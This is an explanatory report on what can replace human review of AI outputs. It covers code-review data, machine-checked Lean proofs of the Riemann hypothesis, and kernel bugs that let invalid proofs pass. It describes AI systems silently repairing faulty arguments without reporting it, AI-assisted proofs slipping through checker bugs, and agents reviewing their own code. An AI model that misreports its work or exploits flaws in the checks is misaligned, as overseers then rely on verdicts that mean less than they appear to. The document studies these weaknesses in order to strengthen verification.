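# Substitutes for human review of AI outputs: verification, proof and third-party evidence

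## What human review does, why it lapses and what a replacement must supply

Human review means that a person inspects a particular AI output before, or soon after, anyone relies on it. For example, an engineer reads a code change before it enters a product, a doctor checks a prescription an AI drafted, or a mathematician works through a proof. When AI systems produce more than people can read, this safeguard weakens and people need a substitute for it. A substitute for human review is any procedure or evidence that justifies relying on an output no person has inspected. The main candidates are machine-checked proofs, tests, AI reviewers, statistical sampling, cryptographic records, certificates, outside audits and insurance.

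Most of the evidence about review comes from software, because programmers keep records of it. A programmer, or an AI agent working for one, proposes a change as a pull request: a bundle of edits that others can comment on, approve or send back before somebody merges it into the main code. In Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026), developers put the AI-generated or AI-assisted share of the code they committed at 42% in 2025, up from 6% in 2023. (Sonar sells tools that check code, which is worth remembering with all of its figures.)

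### The jobs of review

People usually justify code review by the defects it finds. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes older research that found review also spread knowledge, brought newcomers into a project and kept a team aware of its own work. Substitutes are easier to judge if we separate four jobs that review does: finding defects, checking that the output is what somebody wanted, assigning responsibility, and spreading knowledge.

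An output can have no obvious defects and still be the wrong thing. Sam Aaron, who develops music software, asked a language model to make SuperCollider, an old synthesis engine, run inside a web browser's audio system. Half an hour later he had a working demo that made sound, but the model had written its own synthesizer instead of using SuperCollider, as Aaron explained in LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?* (2026). The demo would have passed a test that checked only for sound.

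Approval also identifies a person accountable for a change, which some companies must be able to show outsiders. Honeycomb, which sells software-monitoring tools, requires human review of every change as part of its controls under SOC 2, a standard that auditors use to examine how service companies protect data. Accountability is less clear when one agent writes a change, another agent reviews it and an automated system merges it. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, asked about that case in a 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe, sponsored by the AI review vendor CodeRabbit. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 48% would hold the person who requested the change accountable, and 14% the person who approved it.

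As for knowledge, Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at Honeycomb, asked LeadDev "what if code is landing in production that has zero people understanding it?" A substitute can do one of the four jobs very well and the others not at all. For example, a proof that a program never crashes rules out a whole class of defects, but it doesn't make anyone better informed about the program or accountable for it.

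### How many defects escape

Suppose that N outputs arrive, that a share d of them is defective, and that a reviewer catches a share s of the defective ones. The number of defective outputs that get through is

N × d × (1 − s).

With 1,000 changes, d = 10% and s = 60%, 100 changes are defective; the reviewer catches 60 and misses 40. The 10% is only an illustration. The 60% matches the low end of a range reported in 2008 by Capers Jones, who studied software quality. He found that formal inspections caught 60 to 65% of latent defects, against about 30% for most forms of testing, and LeadDev still cites these figures. However, those inspections were of code written by people, and they were more formal than most review today. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) note in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that review now tends to be brief, with few reviewers and rapid approvals.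 The 60% is therefore probably generous.

If N grows tenfold while reviewing time stays fixed, the result depends on how the reviewer spends that time. The catch rate for skimming and the reviewer's skill at picking risky changes are assumptions in the table below; the rest follows from the formula.

| Changes | How the reviewer spends the time | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Reads all of them, s = 60% | 60 | 40 |
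| 10,000 | Reads one in ten at random, with the old care | 60 | 940 |
| 10,000 | Skims all of them, s falls to 20% | 200 | 800 |
| 10,000 | Reads the riskiest tenth, which holds half the defects | 300 | 700 |
| 10,000 | Reads all of them with the old care (ten times the hours) | 600 | 400 |

In the second row, the reviewer works as hard and as well as before, but escapes rise from 40 to 940. Even with ten times the review hours, there would be 400 escapes. To get back to 40, the catch rate would have to reach 96%, or the share of defective changes would have to fall to 1%. Reviewing only the riskiest changes could save time, but according to Kerner, 68% of respondents in the CodeRabbit-sponsored survey said that reviewers do not consistently know which changes need deeper scrutiny.

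Tenfold growth is a stress test. The increases that companies report are mostly smaller. Honeycomb had about twice as many pull requests as a year earlier with roughly 40% more engineers, so about 1.4 times as many per engineer. Half of the respondents in the CodeRabbit-sponsored survey reported a rise of at least 25% per developer since adopting AI tools, and 67% said that pull requests had also grown in size. CircleCI, which sells automated build and test services, analysed 28 million runs of such pipelines and found throughput up 59%, while the median team's throughput on its main branch, the shared version of the code, fell 7%; O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* cites the analysis as a sign that checking has become a choke point. (The economics of generation outrunning verification comes up with insurance, later.)

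The defect rate may also change. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) reports that CodeRabbit counted 10.83 issues per AI-generated pull request and 6.45 per human one, in a sample of 470 from open-source projects. CodeRabbit is a vendor, and many of the issues it counts may never harm anyone. The formula also treats all defects as equally serious and ignores the good changes a reviewer wrongly rejects. Few organisations have the data to use it. In the survey that Kerner describes, 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production, and 24% said they track no review metrics.

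### How much people still read

Developers mostly report that they look at AI-written code. They are less sure that they understand it.

Sonar surveyed 1,149 developers in October 2025 and published the headline that only 48% always check AI-assisted code before committing it. The 48% are those who "completely agree" that they always check. Another 27% somewhat agreed, 11% were neutral and 14% disagreed, so three quarters agreed at least somewhat. The question also concerned developers checking their own AI-assisted work, which is a weaker safeguard than a colleague's review.

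A year later, 82% of respondents in the CodeRabbit-sponsored survey said that developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that the code runs and passes its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understand AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. In the same survey, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. CodeRabbit sells tools meant to relieve overworked reviewers, and its chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk, low-impact changes ship without human review. Another LeadDev survey found that 28% of respondents used AI tools for code review in 2026, up from 17% in 2025. Among those who still required human review of every line of AI code, 38%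 were spending more time on review than before.

Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had opened on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and found no recorded review for 61% of them. AI reviewers alone handled most of the rest; by the paper's counts, people took part in reviewing about 16% of the total. Much of the 61% figure seems to come from which projects agents work in. When agent-written and human-written pull requests from the same projects were compared, 29% of the agent-written ones went unreviewed, against 35% of the human-written ones, and people took part in reviewing about 30% and 31% respectively. The kind of review differed more. Among the pull requests that got a review, people did the reviewing without any AI involvement for 8% of the agent-written ones and 25% of the human-written ones. About a quarter of human comments on agents' work were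 instructions to an agent, compared with fewer than 2% of those on human work. These records may miss some human review, since a person who reads a change and merges it without comment may leave no trace.

The trend over time is also disputed. Agarwal and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, found that the share of merged agent-written changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, which is the steady rate for human-written changes. By that measure, people were reading more. Yet for 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only reviewer was the developer who had set the agent to work, while the comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Whether agent-written changes get more or less independent review than human-written ones depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer or as an author checking their own work. The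 evidence therefore doesn't show that programmers in general have stopped reading AI code, though some teams have, and a few, including StrongDM, forbid reading it.

### Stricter standards and over-reliance

Many reviewers hold AI-written code to a higher standard, or intend to. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, University of Saskatchewan, 2026) reports a survey that asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Of these, 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes, and 50.9% said they check complicated logic in them more strictly. If time had run out and part of a change remained uncertain, 19.4% would block a human-written change and 43.9% an AI-written one. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause for 14.6% when the change was human-written and 29.3% when it was AI-written. Tests of the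 risky behaviour were what most often satisfied 41.0% of respondents for human-written code, but only 23.8% for AI-written code, where more than half wanted to reason through the critical cases themselves.

Those practices are self-reported, and the respondents had chosen to answer a questionnaire about review. Some behavioural evidence supports their answers, though. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations by Zhong and colleagues, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code. So reviewers do seem to make an effort when they engage with AI-written code.

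This is hard to keep up. Over-reliance on automation means checking a machine's output less than its reliability warrants, and reviewers need not be lazy to do it. A reviewer who has found no errors in thirty changes reasonably expects none in the thirty-first and checks it less carefully, even when it contains one. Polished output makes this worse, and 61% of Sonar's respondents agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable. Fatigue also makes it worse. Fong-Jones told LeadDev that people who review code all day "become tired and start stamping" everything. Being suspicious of AI may not help much. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues with 385 developers, summarised by Rahman and colleagues, labelling a code revision as human or AI work made no statistically detectable difference to whether developers accepted it. Greater complexity led them to accept more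 incorrect revisions.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of such a drift in code review. The study compared each person's earlier and later reviews for 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests during 2025, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and comments on specific lines fell by 22% between the first and last tenth of people's reviews. Approval rates for human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient across the board.

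Yu and colleagues think habituation fits best, arguing that a reviewer who had merely gained justified trust would approve more without inspecting less. That inference seems weaker than they suggest, because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. The agents received updates during the year, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether the agents' code improved. The median wait for a review also rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which probably reflects longer queues.

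If review does become shallower, it may keep getting worse. Agarwal and colleagues built a causal model from 3,100 blog posts and forum threads by practitioners. In the model, a heavier load makes review shallower, and reviewers then learn less about the code, so their next review is worse. The researchers offer this as a theory for others to test.

### Seven questions for any substitute

The same questions apply to every case that follows, whether the check is a proof, a test suite or an insurance policy.

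1. What claim does the check support? "This program sorts every possible list correctly" is a much larger claim than "this program passed 400 tests", and "a careful company made this program" is about something else again.

2. Against what specification? A specification is an exact statement of what an output must satisfy, against which someone can check it. "The result is in ascending order" is a specification for a sorting program, and a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification gap is the difference between what the specification says and what people wanted. A human reviewer can fill part of that gap from memory and common sense. A mechanical check cannot, so somebody has to write down beforehand what "correct" means, and for ordinary business software that involves many judgment calls.

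3. How often do bad outputs pass? False acceptance is the event of a check passing an output that is in fact wrong. There are two rates to keep apart. In the first example above, 40% of defective changes passed. If the reviewer removed the 60 bad changes and nothing else, 940 went through, of which 40 were defective, or about 4%. The user of the output cares about the 4%, which depends on how good the producer was to begin with as well as on the check.

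4. What does one have to trust? The trusted base is everything that must work correctly for a check's verdict to mean what it appears to mean. For a test suite it includes the tests, the machine that runs them, and anyone able to alter either.

5. How independent is the check? Independence is the degree to which its mistakes are unrelated to those of the producer or of another check. Two reviewers who each catch 60% of 100 defects let 16 through if their misses are unrelated, and 40 if they miss the same ones.

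6. Who pays for it? The producer, the buyer and the public have different reasons to want a check to be thorough. When strangers send AI-written changes to an open-source project, its maintainers pay for the review with their own time.

7. Who bears the loss when a bad output passes? It may be someone who had no say in how much checking took place.

Evidence also differs in what it covers and where it comes from. Output-level evidence is about one particular output, such as the test results for a single code change. Producer-level evidence is about the system or company that makes the outputs, such as a certificate for its security practices. One examination of a producer can cover millions of outputs, but it supports only an inference about any one of them. Third-party evidence comes from a body that neither made the output nor relies on it. Such evidence can still lack independence in the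 sense of the fifth question, because an outside laboratory that only reruns the producer's own tests will miss whatever those tests miss.

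## The Riemann hypothesis: a proof checked by software

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeta function, a function on the complex numbers that encodes the distribution of the primes. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call its trivial zeros. According to the hypothesis, all the remaining zeros have real part ½.

Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic as a mathematician, released a proof of it on 20 November 2026. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude. Maier (2026) points out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that somebody announces such a proof every year and almost all of them are wrong. Mathematicians normally find the errors by reading. Alpöge published a four-page note and no paper. The proof consisted of 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, written in Lean, a proof assistant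 in which people or AI systems write proofs so that a computer can check every step. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. On 21 November, before anyone had read it, the Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the statement and the proof were both correct.

Ordinary review is much slower. On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems found with the help of AI models (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

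### Statements, proofs and the kernel

A theorem in Lean has two parts. Here is a very small one:

`theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The text between the colon and the `:=` is the statement, and what follows is the proof. Here the proof is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which makes Lean compute both sides and check that they agree. Longer proofs use earlier theorems, many of them from a shared library called Mathlib. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, reports that Mathlib has nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code, from more than 700 contributors.

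Lean is based on type theory, in which every expression has a type. For example, the type of 4 is "natural number". A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has its stated type, which a program can do mechanically.

Authors rarely write these expressions by hand. They write short instructions, and a large part of Lean called the elaborator expands them into a complete expression. Then the kernel, a small program that decides whether a proof is valid, checks the expression from scratch. The elaborator can have bugs without making a false theorem pass, because the kernel doesn't rely on it. For the same reason, it doesn't matter much who wrote the proof or how they wrote it.

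The kernel accepts a few statements, called axioms, without proof. Most of Mathlib uses three. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, one lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, and one lets a proof treat related objects as equal, as clock arithmetic does with 1 and 13. An author can add more axioms, including one that asserts the theorem to be proved. Lean can print the axioms behind any theorem, and anyone judging an unfamiliar proof should check that list. The list also shows any use of `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof.

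### Is it the right statement?

The communities worked through four criteria: the statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves that statement, and the proof is valid. They took these from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had published eight days before Alpöge's release.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that the statement is the one somebody intended. Only a person can settle that, so the specification gap exists in mathematics too.

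Buzzard's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which rules out positive whole numbers a, b and c with aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. He wrote a short Lean version: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, `n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n`. This statement is false, although it compiles and looks right, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Requiring a, b and c to be positive fixes the statement.

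This mistake would do little harm, because a false statement has no valid proof and anyone who tried to prove it would get stuck. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. For example, a version of Fermat's theorem covering only exponents divisible by 4 would be true, and Fermat knew how to prove it. A proof of that version would compile, and somebody skimming the code could mistake it for a proof of the whole theorem.

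The Riemann hypothesis required little reading because Mathlib already contained a definition of it, which experts in Lean and number theory had reviewed. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is ½.

The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib's version has an arbitrary one there, about −0.977. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, an anonymous guide to the statement, relates that the number theorist David Loeffler first announced a formal version without the condition that s is not 1, and that Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem. Without the condition, if the arbitrary value had been 0, then 1 would have counted as a zero with the wrong real part, and Lean's "Riemann hypothesis" would have been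 trivially false. The value isn't 0, so the condition changes nothing, but it took specialists to notice that the value at 1 needed checking.

Alpöge's release proves five theorems: Mathlib's Riemann hypothesis, a restatement of it, and three about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function. The formal statements of those three came with the release and had no such history of scrutiny. The communities' certificate names only the Riemann hypothesis. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo separately published an explanation of why all five statements mean what they should, linked from Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. By Artificial Wasteland's count, a person has to read about twenty lines to know what Alpöge proved. Those lines depend on Mathlib's definitions, which the reader either trusts or checks in turn.

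### Statements that need thousands of lines

Twenty lines are enough because Mathlib already defines complex numbers, the zeta function and L-functions. When Mathlib lacks a concept, whoever writes the statement must define it and everything the definition depends on.

Buzzard gives two examples in the Xena post. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. That theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, including 26 "sporadic" groups that fit no general pattern. A formal statement has to define every group on the list, and the definitions take around 5,600 lines, scattered through a library of AI-generated code. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of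 the sporadic groups carefully.

He considers Axiom's proof the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof seems to rule out some mistakes but not others. If a definition described the wrong group, the list would omit a real one, the theorem would be false, and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But if a definition were too loose and admitted groups that don't belong, the theorem would be easier to prove and the proof would still be valid, so someone still has to read the 5,600 lines. Proofs about software have the same problem, often without an established library of definitions to use.

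Lean code can also be correct but prove something other than what the accompanying paper is about. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-generated mathematics papers. According to Buzzard, 290 of the theorems came with Lean code, and for around 38 of those, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open in algebra since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

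OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, and Buzzard's impression is that OpenAI published the release while some formalizations were incomplete. But a reader who assumed that every theorem released with Lean code had been proved in Lean would have been wrong about roughly one in eight. As of 12 November, nobody had systematically run the remaining checks, though Buzzard had no reason to think they would fail. OpenAI has also retracted three papers without Lean code from the release because of a sign error.

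### Compiling the code and matching the theorem

Compiling a Lean project means running the elaborator on every file and passing the results to the kernel. Anyone can do this on a laptop for a small project. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, and his machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile it. He told the company he could make no claims about the code until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

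Outsiders compiled the Riemann proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT had compiled all 175,187 files without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release, and dozens of people had reported the same result by the time of the certificate. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files he had used with the official copies, byte for byte (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). An altered Mathlib could have defined the zeta function differently, and every later check would then have applied to a different statement.

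A theorem named `riemannHypothesis` might not state the Riemann hypothesis. Lean code can introduce its own notation or reuse a familiar name, so a line that looks like the hypothesis can mean something trivial. To rule this out, community members wrote a "challenge" file that imports only Mathlib and states the theorem with `sorry` where the proof would go. Two independent programs then confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's library was exactly the one in the challenge file. One of them, comparator, is the tool the Lean Language Reference recommends for any proof that might be malicious.

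### Is the proof valid?

The reference manual uses "malicious" for code that goes out of its way to mislead the user or exploit a bug, and it puts all unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. The reason is that Lean source code can contain programs that run during compilation. Mathematicians use this ability, called metaprogramming, to write new proof instructions. Someone else could use it to give the kernel a definition that ordinary source code cannot express, or to tamper with the computer's memory so that Lean falsely reports success.

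So the checkers worked from an export, a list of every definition, statement and proof expression written out as data. Nothing in an export runs, so malicious code in the original files cannot affect the checking program. Alpöge's proof came to about 61.6 gigabytes in this form. Sutherland published the file with its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes, so anyone can confirm that they are checking the same proof.

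The table shows the status of Sutherland's checks late on the day of the release. Nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean are alternatives to Lean's official kernel.

| Check on 20 November | Result | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 modules | No errors | 16:43 |
| Official kernel rechecks every module | All accepted | about 18:17 |
| Nanoda on the full export | Accepted, in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | 19:05 |
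| Con-leche on the full export | Accepted 1,468,418 declarations, in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | 21:19 |
| Lean4lean on every module | All accepted, five of them after a rerun with a higher step limit | about 21:55 |

The five theorems depend only on the three standard axioms. The official kernel, which checks an export on a single thread, had not yet finished. Older copies of con-leche and of a related kernel, con-ron, gave no result because they did not support one type of definition in the proof. By the following afternoon, the Lean and Mathlib communities listed the official kernel, con-leche and con-ron among the programs that had accepted the export.

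Claude found the proof with Alpöge and wrote con-leche, and Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent's job was to run programs, and others can repeat the runs from the published files. No verdict depended on Claude's judgement, which would have been a serious lack of independence. Nanoda, by the programmer Chris Bailey, has nothing to do with Anthropic. A false theorem could have passed only if an error had affected several programs by different authors in compatible ways.

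Much of the checking ran on volunteers' machines or on machines at MIT and Waterloo, so the producer did not pay for it. The checking also took little computing power, and anyone with about 50 gigabytes of memory and a few dozen processor threads can repeat the con-leche check in minutes.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, released a rewritten proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition of about 300,000. Rubinstein checked the shorter one, which passed six kernels in about five hours. In *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, the Chinese technology writer Jay (2026) reports that volunteers had tried to trim the original by deleting code that the final theorems didn't use, but they could remove only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. Jay also reports that a full build of the original took 21 hours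 on a powerful rented server, while the short version takes one or two hours on an ordinary 12-core machine. Many more people can now check the proof.

### When the kernel is wrong

All of this assumes that kernels accept only valid proofs, but in July 2026 a bug in Lean's official kernel let an invalid one through. Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance, had produced and published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and tripling odd ones and adding 1. The proof contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False, a statement from which everything else follows. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), recounts in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's developers published a fix one hour after the report.

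Roughly, the kernel lost track of one part of a complicated kind of definition before checking that part. Lean's elaborator would have caught the bad definition, so ordinary source code could not exploit the bug. Somebody had to use metaprogramming to pass the definition straight to the kernel. De Moura rejects restricting metaprogramming in response, because an attacker could also write compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions on its own.

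An independent kernel is supposed to catch such cases, but Kumar's proof also passed a week-old copy of nanoda. That copy checked the ingredient that Lean's kernel skipped, but an unrelated bug made it wrongly accept the expression the proof used there. The current nanoda already had a fix. Kumar thinks it was a coincidence that the proof triggered both bugs, though he cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

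Multiplying the miss rates of two unrelated checks, as with the two reviewers earlier, makes sense only if bad outputs aren't chosen to exploit the checks' flaws. A producer that searches for something both kernels accept can combine two unrelated bugs, which makes the multiplied rate a poor estimate. Nominally independent kernels can also share a bug. lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the code. But when Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in the official kernel, nanoda caught every one that turned up.

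Bugs outside the kernel can mislead people too. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits showed a tiny "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem, with the check marks that Lean's editor displays beside a finished proof. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the trick exploited a mismatch between Lean's definition of a text-handling function and its compiled version. The proof's list of axioms reveals the trick, because it includes an extra one that amounts to trusting the compiler. The bug was still present in Lean 4.33.1, the version in which Sutherland compiled the Riemann proof, but that proof cannot have used the trick because it depends only on the three standard axioms.

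In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the organization that develops it, writes that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. But AI models have become very good at finding such bugs, and he thinks the real remedy is a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote that checker, con-leche, and a proof that it is consistent. Lean began to ship with con-leche in October. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, they can all be interpreted as true statements about sets. False has no such interpretation, so con-leche cannot accept a proof of it. This approach does not make the checker slower. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds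 on eight threads.

The remaining trusted base is small. The consistency proof assumes that set theory is consistent, as most mathematicians do. The official Lean kernel checked the proof, which is somewhat circular, but a failure there would require both a real flaw in con-leche and a kernel bug that happened to hide it. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have a bug, so there is con-ron, a translation into the programming language Rust with a proof that it follows con-leche's method. A compiler bug could make both programs wrong only if it existed in the compilers for both languages.

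The size of proof libraries may become the more practical limit. De Moura expects libraries of over a billion lines, and the current way of running outside kernels does not scale that far.

### The written proof may still be wrong

Many AI results come as a paper for people to read and a Lean file for a computer to check. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that a valid Lean proof does not guarantee that the proof in the paper is correct.

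Their simplest example is the claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 that gives −1, while the original gives 1. When they asked for the same argument in Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean file compiled even though the written proof was wrong. An AI that revises its Lean code until it compiles has an incentive to repair or replace a faulty argument, and nothing in the process forces it to report the change.

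Bastounis and colleagues then examined OpenAI's proof, announced in September 2026, that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. One lemma in the paper estimates the size of a solution and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest lemma in the Lean code needs m + 5, which makes it weaker. For another estimate, the Lean code has a different bound and a different argument for it.

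These mismatches are real, but they do less damage than the paper's title suggests. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct. The Lean proof uses the weaker lemma, so the theorem holds even if the stronger one is false. The mismatches could mislead anyone who uses the stronger lemma elsewhere, believing that Lean has checked it.

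They also argue on theoretical grounds that faithful translation into Lean is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem (deciding whether a given program will ever stop). The proof uses texts that define a number without establishing that it exists. A faithful translator would have to work out whether the number exists, and no algorithm can do that for every such text. The argument seems correct but not very worrying, because it concerns a translator that never fails on any text, human translators face the same limit, and few papers depend on a number whose existence nobody can settle.

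The accompanying example is more useful in practice. If a text refers to the smallest number with some property and no number has it, Lean's usual function for this returns 0, and the translation still compiles. This 0 is arbitrary, like the value at ζ(1).

Meta's attempt to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean shows how badly translation can go on ordinary material. Meta reported 45,000 verified declarations and had used mostly other AI systems to check that they were faithful. It reported that 56% of the target statements in one of the books had been formalized. Jack McCarthy went through that book's statements and could not find a single accurate one, even though Lean had checked the proofs.

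Some methods partly address the problem of matching a formal proof to the written argument. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes a method that splits a written proof into segments and formalizes each one separately, so that the Lean proof has to follow the original argument. *LeanSide* (2026) surveys ways to measure faithfulness, including tests of whether a system repairs an invalid step without reporting it. *Symbolic Informalization* (2026) instead describes generating the prose from the formal proof by fixed rules, but acknowledges that no automatic method can compare an informal statement with its formal version, because ordinary mathematical language has no formal definition. Bastounis and colleagues object that translating a formal proof back into prose leaves the problem unsolved, since someone must still show that the new text matches the original argument. That objection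 matters less to a reader who wants a correct explanation, whether or not it is the original one.

Bastounis and colleagues also asked ChatGPT to look for discrepancies in the two Navier–Stokes estimates, and it described each mismatch in a little over three minutes. This kind of AI comparison looks like a quick way to find discrepancies between a paper and its Lean code, though it can't certify that the two agree.

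Torres observes that the Riemann proof has no written version, so there can be no mismatch between the two. The proof did come with a note, which a kernel does not check. In it Alpöge mentioned written versions of more than 250,000 pages. Le Fil IA's *« C’était une blague »* (2026), a summary of a Numerama article, reports that he admitted three days after the release that the figure was a joke. (Le Fil IA's AI agents write its summaries, and it publishes them before any person has read them.) The figure had already spread as fact, and Jay was still using it three days later to estimate how many pages the shorter proof would fill.

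### Understanding and explanation

Code review both catches defects and spreads knowledge, and peer review of mathematics does the same. A referee who works through a proof learns why the theorem is true, but certification by software gave no one that understanding. Alpöge himself called the code "full of garbage", but pointed out that it compiles.

This has happened before on a smaller scale. The mathematician Peter Scholze had lingering doubts about one of his own proofs, and a team led by Johan Commelin verified it in Lean. The team checked and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, according to slides published by Lean (2026). Scholze could already explain his argument, however, while mathematicians still need an explanation of the software-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

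How much this matters depends on what the proof is for. Someone who only needs to know that the hypothesis is true, perhaps because another theorem assumes it, can rely on the certificate. But mathematicians wanted a proof largely for the ideas it would contain. Bastounis and colleagues quote a September 2026 declaration initiated by 25 Fields medalists, which calls solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding.

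People began explaining the proof almost at once, with a great deal of help from AI. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online atlas, divides the argument into 14 components. It locates the difficulty in a single estimate for sums over primes, which draws on several advanced parts of number theory; the steps from that estimate to the hypothesis are comparatively well understood. Rubinstein is writing a guide in the style of classical number theory with Claude, Codex and Gemini, which had reached 265 pages two days after the release. The guide derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 further assumptions. It does not yet prove any of these outright, so the reader still has to rely on the Lean code for those steps.

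## lean-zip: a program proved correct by AI

Lean is a programming language as well as a proof assistant, so one project can contain a program and a theorem about it. The kernel checks the theorem's proof the same way it checks a proof about the zeta function. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, ran an experiment in which Claude rewrote zlib in Lean and proved properties of the result, lean-zip. The original zlib is a C library for lossless data compression, and a great many systems contain a copy.

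In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026) describes four steps in the work. Claude first wrote a readable Lean implementation of zlib's format, including DEFLATE, the compression method at its core. This version then passed the C library's existing tests. Next, Claude stated and proved several of its properties as theorems. The fourth step, still unfinished when de Moura wrote, was a faster version with a proof that it behaves like the readable one. Claude had no special training in theorem proving and worked with little human guidance. Pant (2026), a leader of verification teams at Amazon Web Services (AWS), says in the talk *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* that the work took about a week and the proof is 32,000 lines long.

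Senjak and Hofmann had proved a similar program correct by hand a decade earlier. In *An implementation of Deflate in Coq* (2016), they wrote a DEFLATE compressor and decompressor in another proof assistant and proved that each reverses the other. lean-zip was new because it showed that a general-purpose AI could do this in a week.

### The main theorem

In words, decompressing a compressed buffer returns the original data, as long as the data is under a size limit. In symbols, for every sequence of bytes d and every compression level ℓ,

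if size(d) < 2³⁰, then decompress(compress(d, ℓ)) = ok d.

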